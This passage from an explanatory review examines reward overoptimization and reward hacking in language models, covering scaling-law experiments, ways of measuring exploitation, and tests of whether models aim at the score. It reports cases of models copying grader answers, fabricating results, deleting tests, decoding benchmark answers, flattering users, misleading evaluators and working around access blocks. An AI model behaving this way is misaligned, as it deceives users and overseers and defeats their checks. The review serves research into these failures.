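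The experiments do not test adversarial Goodhart. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the fitted laws may break down for models that can. Anyone who extrapolates these curves to a much more capable system ignores that warning, whether the result is reassuring or alarming.

### Training without a separate reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model. They read the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty backwards, so that any policy implies a reward for each answer. With β now standing for the penalty's weight, that reward is

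implied reward = β × ln(new probability / starting probability) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels when both answers are to the same prompt. A developer using direct preference optimization (DPO) can therefore put the implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust the policy directly until the formula predicts which answers people preferred.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty weights. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with those in the dataset, and they used the policy's win rate in place of the gold reward.

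With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the penalty loosened and policies moved further from their starting point. For the largest policies with loose penalties, the win rate usually peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

In this kind of training, the policy learns from a fixed set of comparisons between existing answers and never receives a score or reward for anything it writes. This is good evidence that optimization against preference data can lower quality without any pursuit of reward. It is a less clear case of Goodhart's law, because there is no separate proxy score to track. Rafailov and colleagues suspect that the cause differs from the one in ordinary RLHF, and they point to how little the comparisons constrain the policy's behaviour on other answers.

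The formula that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fit these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but can't show which of the two formulas describes it. The choice matters for extrapolation because the formulas can give similar values near the peak and then fall at very different rates.

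### Repeating the feedback

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimize again. From their reinforcement learning formula, Gao and colleagues predicted the result of splitting a distance d into k such rounds:

gold reward = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak after four rounds would be four times as far out and four times as high as with one round. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail once the number of rounds, k, becomes large enough.

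Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model that supplied the preferences had 7 billion. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats.

The best approach was to train each new reward model on the comparisons from every round so far and restart the policy from its original weights. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive even at large distances, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Some overoptimization remained under every approach, and the gains began to level off after three rounds. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, since an average can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers.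 At large distances, the two distributions moved apart again in every round.

Continuing from the previous round's policy worked worst, even though it is closer to what the formula assumes. Those policies overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to prolonged optimization, which had left the policy with less varied answers to learn from. The result shows that correcting the proxy may not be enough once the policy has learned to exploit it. It doesn't cleanly refute the formula, however, because each round ran for a fixed 6,000 steps instead of stopping near the peak.

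### How much more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the gold reward depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat optimization as choosing among answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws is on average about σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. Since M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, they can't support a choice better than the best of those. Under these assumptions Aouad and colleagues prove that

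average gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. For example, if M is 300,000 and p is one in 1,000, the logarithm is 6.4. Allowing the policy to move more than 6.4 nats then cannot raise the limit. The bound caps the gain but does not imply that the true reward falls beyond that point.

The researchers tested the predicted dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained proxies of each size on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, a fixed policy wrote 8,192 answers. The researchers then used the proxies either to select among these answers by best-of-n or to reweight them exponentially, which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward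 at any level of optimization.

This peak gain grew almost linearly with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The tests for that proxy could not distinguish √(ln M) from ln M, but for the larger proxies they favoured √(ln M).

Returns diminish steeply under both forms, but at different rates. The measured range covers a 500-fold increase in comparisons. To get the same gain again, a developer would need about 150 million comparisons if the gain follows ln M, and about 1.2 billion if it follows √(ln M).

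The result has several limits. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy, so the experiment covers only selection from a fixed set of answers, not effects that emerge as a policy changes. They increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest set of comparisons covered only two prompts. A developer can get the peak gain only by stopping at the peak, which the researchers found using the gold reward. They leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

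### Newer curves from trained policies

Recent experiments with trained policies show overoptimization curves of more than one shape. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as proxy judges. Each judge read two new stories from the policy and picked the better one, and DPO then updated the policy. *Answer-Only* judges gave only a verdict, while *Thinking* judges wrote out their reasoning first. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on which Reddit stories got more votes, compared the policies in pairs to give them chess-style ratings.

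When the Thinking judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the Elo scale used in chess, that 302-point gap means the gold judge would prefer the peak policy's story to the later policy's about 85% of the time. The same judge without training in judging stories produced a policy that never reached 803 but finished higher, at 542. The better judge therefore depends on when the developer stops training.

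A judge's accuracy on existing stories poorly predicted how good a policy it would train. Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories, but Answer-Only judges produced policies with a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so the experiment can't show that the written reasoning caused the lower peaks. In another test, a Thinking judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

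In some of these runs, the gold rating did not fall from its peak. With an 8-billion-parameter Answer-Only judge, the policy's gold rating was highest at the last recorded step. Loosening the DPO penalty 50-fold raised the peak rating from under 400 to over 1,100, so moving further from the starting policy improved the policy in that range.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the usual rise and fall in gold score when the proxy is a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge checks an answer against. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240. The proxy kept rising to 72%, but the policy was worse by step 600. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

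Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found almost no initial rise in accuracy. He trained small policies on school mathematics problems, with a language model judging whether each solution looked correct. Because the answers were known, he could measure accuracy without a gold model. In the most extreme case, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 62% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Under the strongest judge, acceptance rose by 11 or 12 percentage points, while accuracy ended where it began. No combination of policy and judge gained more than about 4 points of accuracy on average. Wang notes that this is not overoptimization in the sense of Gao and colleagues, in which optimizing the proxy first improves true performance and then worsens it.

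The 2022 curves show quality rising and then falling for particular proxies, policies and ranges of optimization, but this hump is often mistaken for a law. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* concludes from the curves that too much training on a flawed score will eventually lower quality, and that this "proves Goodhart's law". As Wahi points out, an imperfect proxy does not by itself guarantee a curve of any particular shape. Predicting a fall in a new system requires measurements from that system or a reason to think it resembles one that declined.

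### Whether larger policies overoptimize more

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters optimized against the same proxies. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers had expected the larger policy to peak earlier. That might happen if overoptimization came from a policy's own search for exploits, because a more capable policy might find them sooner. The researchers suggest that a larger policy may just be a more accurate model of the human-written answers it first learned to imitate.

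Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and later experiments had different results. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three larger policies by counting how often the training judge marked a criterion as met but a panel of stronger models did not.

| Experiment | Policy sizes (billions of parameters) | What changed with a larger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2 and 6 | Peak at almost the same KL divergence, similar gap between scores |
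| Rafailov and colleagues | 1, 2.8 and 6.9 | Less overoptimization; the smallest declined almost at once |
| Raychev and colleagues, Answer-Only judge | 0.6 to 8 | Higher gold ratings |
| Raychev and colleagues, Thinking judge | 0.6 to 8 | The largest had the highest peak but declined earliest, from about step 130 |
| Wang | 0.5 and 1.5 | No consistent effect; it varied with the judge and the threshold |
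| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | 7, 14 and 32 | Higher reference reward, but wrongly credited criteria grew at a comparable rate |

These experiments differ in training method, proxy and measure of quality, so the table can't isolate the effect of size. It does show that the 2022 result doesn't prove that capability makes no difference, but the claim that larger policies always exploit a proxy faster is no better supported.

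Comparing policies of different sizes would be a weak test of run-time search even if the results agreed. A larger network may learn more from each update, and so pick up an exploit sooner through training alone. Raychev and colleagues say that their curves do not show why the largest policy declined first. If two policies overoptimize equally, both may be too weak to search for exploits.

### What the curves cannot show

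Trivial and important changes to a policy can produce the same KL divergence, so it is not a common scale for optimization. Suppose a policy opens its answers with one of two equally good phrases, chosen at random, and training makes it always use the first. This adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of KL divergence and affects nothing that anyone cares about. Ten independent changes of this kind add 6.9 nats. If the program-writing model goes from using its exploit once in 1,000 outputs to using it every time, that also adds 6.9 nats.

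Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods, though it gave them clean trends within one method. The KL divergence at which performance falls also varies between set-ups, so a value that is safe for one system may not be safe for another. OpenAI researchers could typically reach about 10 nats on tasks such as summarization before the true objective fell, whereas the first-round policies of Wolf and colleagues collapsed at around 200 nats.

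The curves also don't show whether a model is pursuing the score, because a model acting out of habit can give the same answers and so produce the same curves. A steeper fall in gold reward isn't stronger evidence that the model is pursuing the score.

Finally, a gold model only approximates human judgment. Gao and colleagues point out that labels can differ from what people want, for instance when an answer only appears to do what a rater intended, and their experiment does not capture overoptimization from that source. Reward models also tend to share errors, so a gold model may give a high score to the same exploit that a proxy rewards. In the question about something full of holes, for example, the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge.

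The gold judge used by Raychev and colleagues agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of human-written story pairs, but this doesn't show that it can judge stories from a heavily optimized policy. In one setting where the Answer-Only policy earned a higher gold rating than its Thinking counterpart, 94% of the Answer-Only stories at the peak began with the same line. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from two settings, it preferred the Answer-Only story in 42, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

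## Measuring exploitation in systems trained on ratings and automatic tests

Most tasks have no gold model, and where one exists, it may share the proxy's mistakes. Researchers can instead check a system's outputs against something its training did not reward, such as hidden tests, an answer key or the judgement of people with plenty of time to review them.

### Setting up the measurement

Suppose a developer trains a model to write programs that pass a set of visible tests. To find out how much of the improvement is real, the developer writes hidden tests and gives the model the same 200 tasks before and after training. Someone also reads the log of every attempt to look for exploits, such as printing the expected answers.

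| Result on 200 tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the visible tests | 100 | 160 |
| Passes the hidden tests | 90 | 96 |
| Uses an exploit, and passes the visible tests with it | 2 | 50 |

After training, many more programs pass the visible tests, but only six more pass the hidden ones. Without the first column, readers couldn't tell whether training had raised the exploit rate or the model had always used exploits this often. The trained model uses an exploit in 25% of its attempts, and those same attempts make up 31% of the ones that pass the visible tests. Both percentages are correct, so a published exploit rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

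Hidden tests and action logs catch different exploits. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave language models practical computing tasks with tools for running code and handling files. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. It came across a file meant for the grader and copied the answers from it. Because the submitted result was correct, only the log of the model's actions revealed the exploit. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small classifier and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions, saw that the script never opened the classifier, and submitted an empty file with invented figures. Recomputing the results on hidden data exposed the fabrication. Thaman therefore scores correctness and exploitation separately, so a run can count as both.

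The right check also depends on what the exploit acts on. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts exploits into those that inflate surface features such as length, those that reach an acceptable answer by faulty reasoning, those that take advantage of a judge's weaknesses, and those that alter the tests or tools. A patient reader may notice padding but cannot see that a program rewrote its own test file.

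### Ratings that favour length and agreement

The answer-length experiment by Singhal and colleagues includes the before-and-after comparison, but its independent check is weak because the simulated judges may have shared the reward model's bias toward longer answers.

*Sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, is harder to measure because agreeing with someone is often correct. One method is to ask the same question with and without a hint of the user's opinion and count how often the answer follows the hint. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found such shifts in five AI assistants. They also found that answers matching a user's views were more likely to win in human preference data, so training on that data can reinforce agreement. Some forms of sycophancy grew when they trained a model against a reward model,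 but the model was already sycophantic before that training began, so training on ratings can't explain all of it.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened a reward that had limited sycophancy. The update had done well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users before release. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy.

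This case is unusual because the developer named the training signal it suspected. It is less useful as a measurement because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no exploit rate, so nobody outside the company can work out how much the user ratings contributed. The trial with users also had a flaw that any developer could repeat. If people like flattery, asking them whether they like the model is not an independent check for flattery.

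In a stranger example from 2026, a reward model that OpenAI had built to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona scored answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures above comparable answers that didn't. According to Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the trained models learned to mention creatures, and OpenAI then spread the habit by training further models on their outputs. Mentioning goblins is harmless, which makes the case easier to interpret, because it is hard to think of a reason for the habit other than the score.

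### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured whether ordinary training on ratings makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch when nobody has asked the model to deceive. Earlier researchers had often induced misleading behaviour on purpose. For example, when Sharma and colleagues tested whether a model could mislead people, they told it in the prompt to be deceptive.

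The experiments used two kinds of task with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. People without time limits had already determined the correct answers. In the second, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, about 34 on average.

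The researchers trained two policies on the reading task, each against a different reward model. One reward model had learned from human judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. The researchers lacked enough human ratings to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing its problem's two simplest tests.

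Then 35 evaluators judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements, saw each question only once, and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Training score | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
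| Reading, reward model for arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | +18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Without this restriction, the trained model might have looked more convincing only because it failed on different questions. Evaluators reported that the trained models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers, and wrote programs that were less readable but avoided the common errors people look for.

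The evaluators were poor judges from the start. Their error rate on the reading task was already above 40%, and guessing between the two options would give 50%. The experiment therefore shows the effect of training under weak oversight. Evaluators had only three minutes for a 5,000-token passage, and people with more time might have resisted the arguments, although many real users check even less.

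The programming result also has a simpler explanation than the paper's title suggests. Training rewarded programs for passing simple tests, and the evaluators mostly wrote simple tests. The reward correlated with their judgements at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' judgements. A policy could therefore improve at passing such tests without learning anything about people. This is still a failure, because the evaluators accepted wrong programs despite having an incentive to catch them.

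All three policies had only about 7 billion parameters and are now several generations old. The design is still a good model for new studies, but the percentages are weak evidence of how often a 2026 assistant misleads its users.

### A legal score that ignored the answer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. They scored each answer on its citations, legal jargon and length. They logged correctness, the true objective, throughout but did not reward it. They trained the model with group relative policy optimization, which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

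The proxy score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. On 320 questions not used in training, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Before training, the model answered 288 of these questions and got 160 right. Afterwards it answered only 35 and got 23 right, and its other outputs had no answer in the required form.

The missing answers may be due to a technical limit. The researchers had capped outputs at 256 tokens, and the prompt told the model to give its answer last. Outputs averaged 250 tokens during the second half of training, so many may have been cut off before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish this from a learned tendency to avoid answering. The length reward is the underlying cause either way, but if the cap is the problem, raising it might restore many of the answers.

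The size of the decline also depends on how the check treats a missing answer. Accuracy counts it as wrong. Under a point score in which a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point and a missing one earns nothing, the average fell only from 0.10 to 0.03. A client who would act on a wrong answer might prefer the point score, while a client who needs a decision would prefer accuracy. Researchers should choose between them before looking at the results.

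Sahoo and Shenk also prove that a policy that never answers is optimal under their proxy. The proof assumes that leaving out the answer doesn't change an output's citations, jargon or length. An output that does answer, with the same citations, jargon and length, therefore gets the same score, so the proof shows that leaving out the answer doesn't lower the score, but it doesn't show that training favours leaving it out.

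The decline seemed to begin early. On a separate set of 84 questions, accuracy was 50% at step 15 of 476, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45. Over those steps, the logged KL divergence rose from 0.0009 to 0.007 nats, less than a thousandth of the 10 nats that OpenAI could typically reach on tasks such as summarization.

These figures are inconsistent if the divergence is for whole answers. By the bound that Wahi uses, a policy 0.007 nats from its starting point can differ from it in true accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, and the policy at step 15 can differ from it by at most about 2. True accuracy could then have fallen by at most about 8 points between the two checkpoints, but the measured fall was 17. Part of the difference could be chance, since 17 points is only 14 answers out of 84. The logged divergence may also be an average per token, as is common in training software. At 136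 tokens, the average output length near the start of training, 0.007 nats per token is about 1 nat per answer. A fall in accuracy at that divergence would still be early, but far less surprising.

This was one model trained once, with one set of reward weights. The fall on the 320 questions is much too large to be due to chance, but the study gives no basis for predicting a similar fall under a reward that includes correctness.

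Two of the study's diagnostic tools failed. One scored how lawyerly an output looked, but the score depended almost entirely on length. Training pushed it close to its maximum, where it could no longer separate good outputs from bad. The other checked whether citations had a plausible form. It accepted all 12 case names that the software extracted from the trained model's outputs on the 84 questions, including one odd name that appeared five times. Some of these may be real cases with shortened names, and only a search of a legal database could show which. A check that measures the same features as the proxy is not independent of it, even if training never uses the check.

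### Exploit rates before and after reinforcement learning

In most recent measurements, researchers instead give a finished model new tasks with automatic checks and count how often it exploits them. The model was not trained on the score it exploits in these tests, so a high rate shows only that it already had a tendency to exploit. To connect that tendency to training pressure, researchers need to compare the model with one that had less of the training in question.

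Thaman tested 13 models from four companies. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly by imitation and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3's exploit rate was 0.6%, and lower than R1-Zero's in all four families of tasks. Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association between reinforcement learning and exploitation, but not a clean test of reinforcement learning's effect, because all of the training after pretraining differed.

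Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of open models in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. *Specification gaming* means meeting the letter of a task or check in a way its designers did not intend. The second model in each pair had gone through additional reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, and its exploit rate was 32% to 170% higher than the first model's. The average relative increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in other settings, which fits with the inclusion of coding problems in these models' training.

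Both studies use DeepSeek-V3 as the model with less reinforcement learning, but their results differ greatly. In Thaman's tasks, its exploitation rate is about 23 times lower than R1-Zero's. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's rate was 56% higher than V3's. The studies used different comparison models and tasks, so neither ratio is a general estimate of the effect of reinforcement learning. Ratios also depend heavily on the starting rate. A rise from 0.5% to 1.5% and a rise from 20% to 60% are both relative increases of 200%.

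Some of the increase may come from greater ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues observed that models without the extra training sometimes made too little progress on complicated tasks to reach the exploit. The researchers also couldn't inspect the training data of the leading companies' models, so they can't say how much exploitation came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much came from the general style of reasoning that such training produces.

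Their settings include several outside programming. In one, a model acts as a customer service agent and must give every customer a link for rating the conversation. Some customers are friendly and some are hostile. The exploit rate is the share of hostile customers who don't get the link minus the share of friendly customers who don't, so ordinary forgetfulness cancels out. But the researchers count negative differences as zero, which makes some random variation look like exploitation. If a model forgot the link half the time with both kinds of customers, tests with 100 customers of each kind would show an exploit rate of nearly 3% on average.

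#### How much a low rate can show

Small samples give imprecise estimates of low rates. The confidence intervals in Thaman's benchmark imply about 275 scored observations for each model. A model with no exploits in 275 observations could still have a true rate of 1.3%. One exploit would be 0.4% and two would be 0.7%, so the reported rate of 0.6% can't be a simple proportion of that sample. The large differences the paper reports between models are much more reliable than the small ones.

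To check the exploit-detection software, Thaman read 50 runs it had flagged and 50 it hadn't. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. This is reassuring when the measured exploit rate is high, but finding no exploits in 50 unflagged runs is consistent with up to 7% of all unflagged runs containing one. That would be far more than a measured exploit rate of 0.6%.

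Exploitation rates also depend on the agent's access to grading materials. When Thaman hid files that the agent didn't need, used stricter checks, protected the grading code and varied intermediate results, exploitation across all models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success was almost unchanged, at 82.8% compared with 83.2%. Reducing file access alone cut exploitation by 36.9%. An exploitation rate therefore describes a model together with its test environment, and the same model can look honest or dishonest depending on which files it can access.

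### When cheating obscures a capability measurement

METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI systems, encountered this problem when it measured the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR reports a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, measured in hours of work for a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

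METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting a cheating attempt as either a failure or a success requires an assumption about whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Excluding such attempts avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the general trend, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

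The spread from 11 hours to 270 shows how much the result depends on how cheating is treated, not how often Sol cheated, and METR's summary gives no overall exploit rate. METR also expects the wording of its prompts and task instructions to affect the rate. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues explicitly told models not to record invalid sales to meet a quota, exploitation in that setting fell almost to zero. A similar instruction did much less to stop models from writing code to satisfy an incorrect test.

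METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review its post. METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions, but that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Rogero's review collects other rates from 2026, and their denominators differ. Cursor, which makes coding software, used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. The model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, another set of programming tasks. Transluce, a research organization, searched records of real coding sessions for false claims of success and interference with monitoring, and classed nearly 2% of sessions as severe.

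METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR's wider Frontier Risk Report covers internal models at four companies. The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of successful runs on the Frontier Risk Report's hardest tasks involved cheating. These percentages can't be ranked against each other. The 63% and 16% are shares of successes, the 80% is a share of attempts, and the 2% is a share of ordinary working sessions that met a stricter standard.

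The 2026 results also disagree on whether more capable models exploit tests more often. Rogero reports that Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models, and that *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark of coding tasks that models can pass only by cheating, found the same except among Claude models. *SpecBench*, which uses long coding tasks, found less exploitation by more capable models.

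### Comparing the cases

The table's last column shows whether anyone knows that training rewarded the exploit. "Partly" means that researchers know which model had more reinforcement learning but not which behaviour that training rewarded.

| Case | Proxy | Independent check | Size of effect | Training pressure known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues, answer length | Reward model | Comparison at equal length, simulated judges | 98% of the score gain came from length; judges still preferred the trained model | Yes |
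| GPT-4o update | Several rewards, including user ratings | No launch test for sycophancy | No published rate | Yes, by OpenAI's account, but mixed with other changes |
| Wen and colleagues, reading | Two reward models | Answers settled without time limits | Evaluators approved 24 points more of the wrong answers | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | Two simple tests | All of the problem's tests | Evaluators approved 18 points more of the wrong programs | Yes |
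| Sahoo and Shenk | Citations, jargon and length | Correct legal answers | Accuracy fell 43 points | Yes, though an output limit may explain much of it |
| Thaman, DeepSeek models | Automatic checks in new tasks | Recomputed results and action logs | 0.6% and 13.9% of runs | Partly |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Scores and instructions in new tasks | A rule for each setting | Relative increase of 32% to 170% | Partly |
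| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Automatic scoring of software tasks | Review for cheating | Time horizon of 11.3 to over 270 hours | No |

The strongest evidence about the effects of training pressure comes from small experiments in which researchers controlled the reward. The most striking exploits appear in leading commercial models, but outsiders know the least about how those models came to use them.

### Mistakes in interpreting exploit rates

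Measuring how often a model uses an exploit requires the total number of runs, including the uneventful ones that nobody wrote about. People often infer a rate from a vivid example alone. Rogero reports that Anthropic found two runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decoded the answers, and sixteen in which it tried and failed. These runs prove that the model can do this, but without the total they don't show how often it does.

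Tasks built to invite exploits can also mislead. In one coding setting used by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, one of the tests is wrong, so a correct program can't pass them all. In another, the model must submit an answer for a task whose description is missing. These settings are useful for comparing models, because even a weak one can find the exploit. But they measure what a model does when honest work can't earn full marks, which isn't the case in most everyday tasks. When the researchers told models to skip any task they couldn't do, exploitation of the missing description fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7%.

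Harder tasks can lead to more exploitation even when an honest solution is possible. Thaman made harder versions of the same tasks, which typically took 23 steps to solve honestly instead of 12, and left the available exploits unchanged. All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the harder versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0% to 1.2%. Neither change is statistically significant alone, but the pattern across the 13 models is. A developer who measures exploitation on easy tasks may therefore underestimate it on the harder tasks that customers bring.

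Researchers also need a baseline to tell how much of a behaviour training caused. Suppose a trained assistant agrees with a user's wrong opinion 30% of the time. Training on ratings explains very little of that behaviour if the starting model agreed 28% of the time, but may explain most of it if the starting model agreed 5% of the time. The baseline model must also lack the relevant training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the smallest increase in a pair where the first model had already learned to imitate reasoning written by two models trained with reinforcement learning. That model may have picked up some of their habits, which would make the effect of further training look smaller.

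A low rate of exploitation in a finished model does not show that training pressure was weak. Suppose a model starts deleting failing tests during training, and the exploit spreads to 40% of its attempts. The developers notice, protect the test files and resume training until the rate is 0.5%. An outsider who tests the finished model sees only the 0.5%. The original pressure was strong, and it may still be reinforcing some other exploit that the developers haven't found. Rogero reports that when the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain commands for reaching GitHub, where solutions can be found, agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

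Corrections can also work in some settings but not others. Rogero describes an Anthropic study in which a model that had learned to exploit its tests also began to misbehave in other ways, including deception. Further training on human ratings removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. METR writes that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

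Developers could make low exploit rates much easier to interpret by publishing the rate before each correction, the number of corrections, and the rate on tasks they did not use to find or fix the exploits.

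## Testing whether a trained system is itself aiming at the score

If the program-writing model prints the expected test answers in 25% of its attempts, it may be aiming for a high score, as the run-time version of a Goodhart argument requires. But other explanations are also consistent with that rate.

### Four explanations of the same exploit

Training may have strengthened a *habit* of printing expected answers whenever tests are visible, which the model follows without working out what this will achieve. Or the model may have the *goal of passing the check*, in which case it looks for any way to make the tests pass and finds that printing answers is easiest.

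Alternatively, the model may aim at the score as a means to something else, such as being deployed or keeping developers from changing its weights. The captive who copied from the answer key also aimed at the score as a means. Finally, the model may aim at the score for its own sake. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer depends only on what a system chooses, so a system that aims at the score as a means could also meet it.

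The explanations predict different behaviour when the situation changes.

| Change | Habit | Goal of passing the check | Score as a means | Score for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new check has an unfamiliar flaw | Repeats the old exploit or uses none | Looks for the new flaw | Looks for the new flaw if a high score still helps | Looks for the new flaw |
| The visible tests stop counting towards the score | Carries on | Carries on | Turns to whatever now counts | Turns to whatever now counts |
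| The model can edit its recorded score without passing | Ignores the chance | Ignores the chance | Takes it if the edited score would bring what it wants | Takes it |
| A high score stops bringing anything else | Carries on | Carries on | Loses interest | Carries on |

No single row separates all four columns, so a researcher needs more than one test. The predictions also assume that the model notices the change and believes it, which is often the hardest part to arrange. One model can also fit different columns in different settings. For example, it may flatter people out of habit in ordinary chat but reason about graders when a coding task resembles its training.

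### Removing the reason for an exploit

A simple way to test whether an exploit is a habit is to remove whatever it was supposed to achieve and see whether it continues. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026) distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". Its author complains that Claude Opus makes work look more successful than it is. The model readily agrees that the author dislikes this behaviour but continues anyway, even though a system trying to satisfy the user would have a reason to stop.

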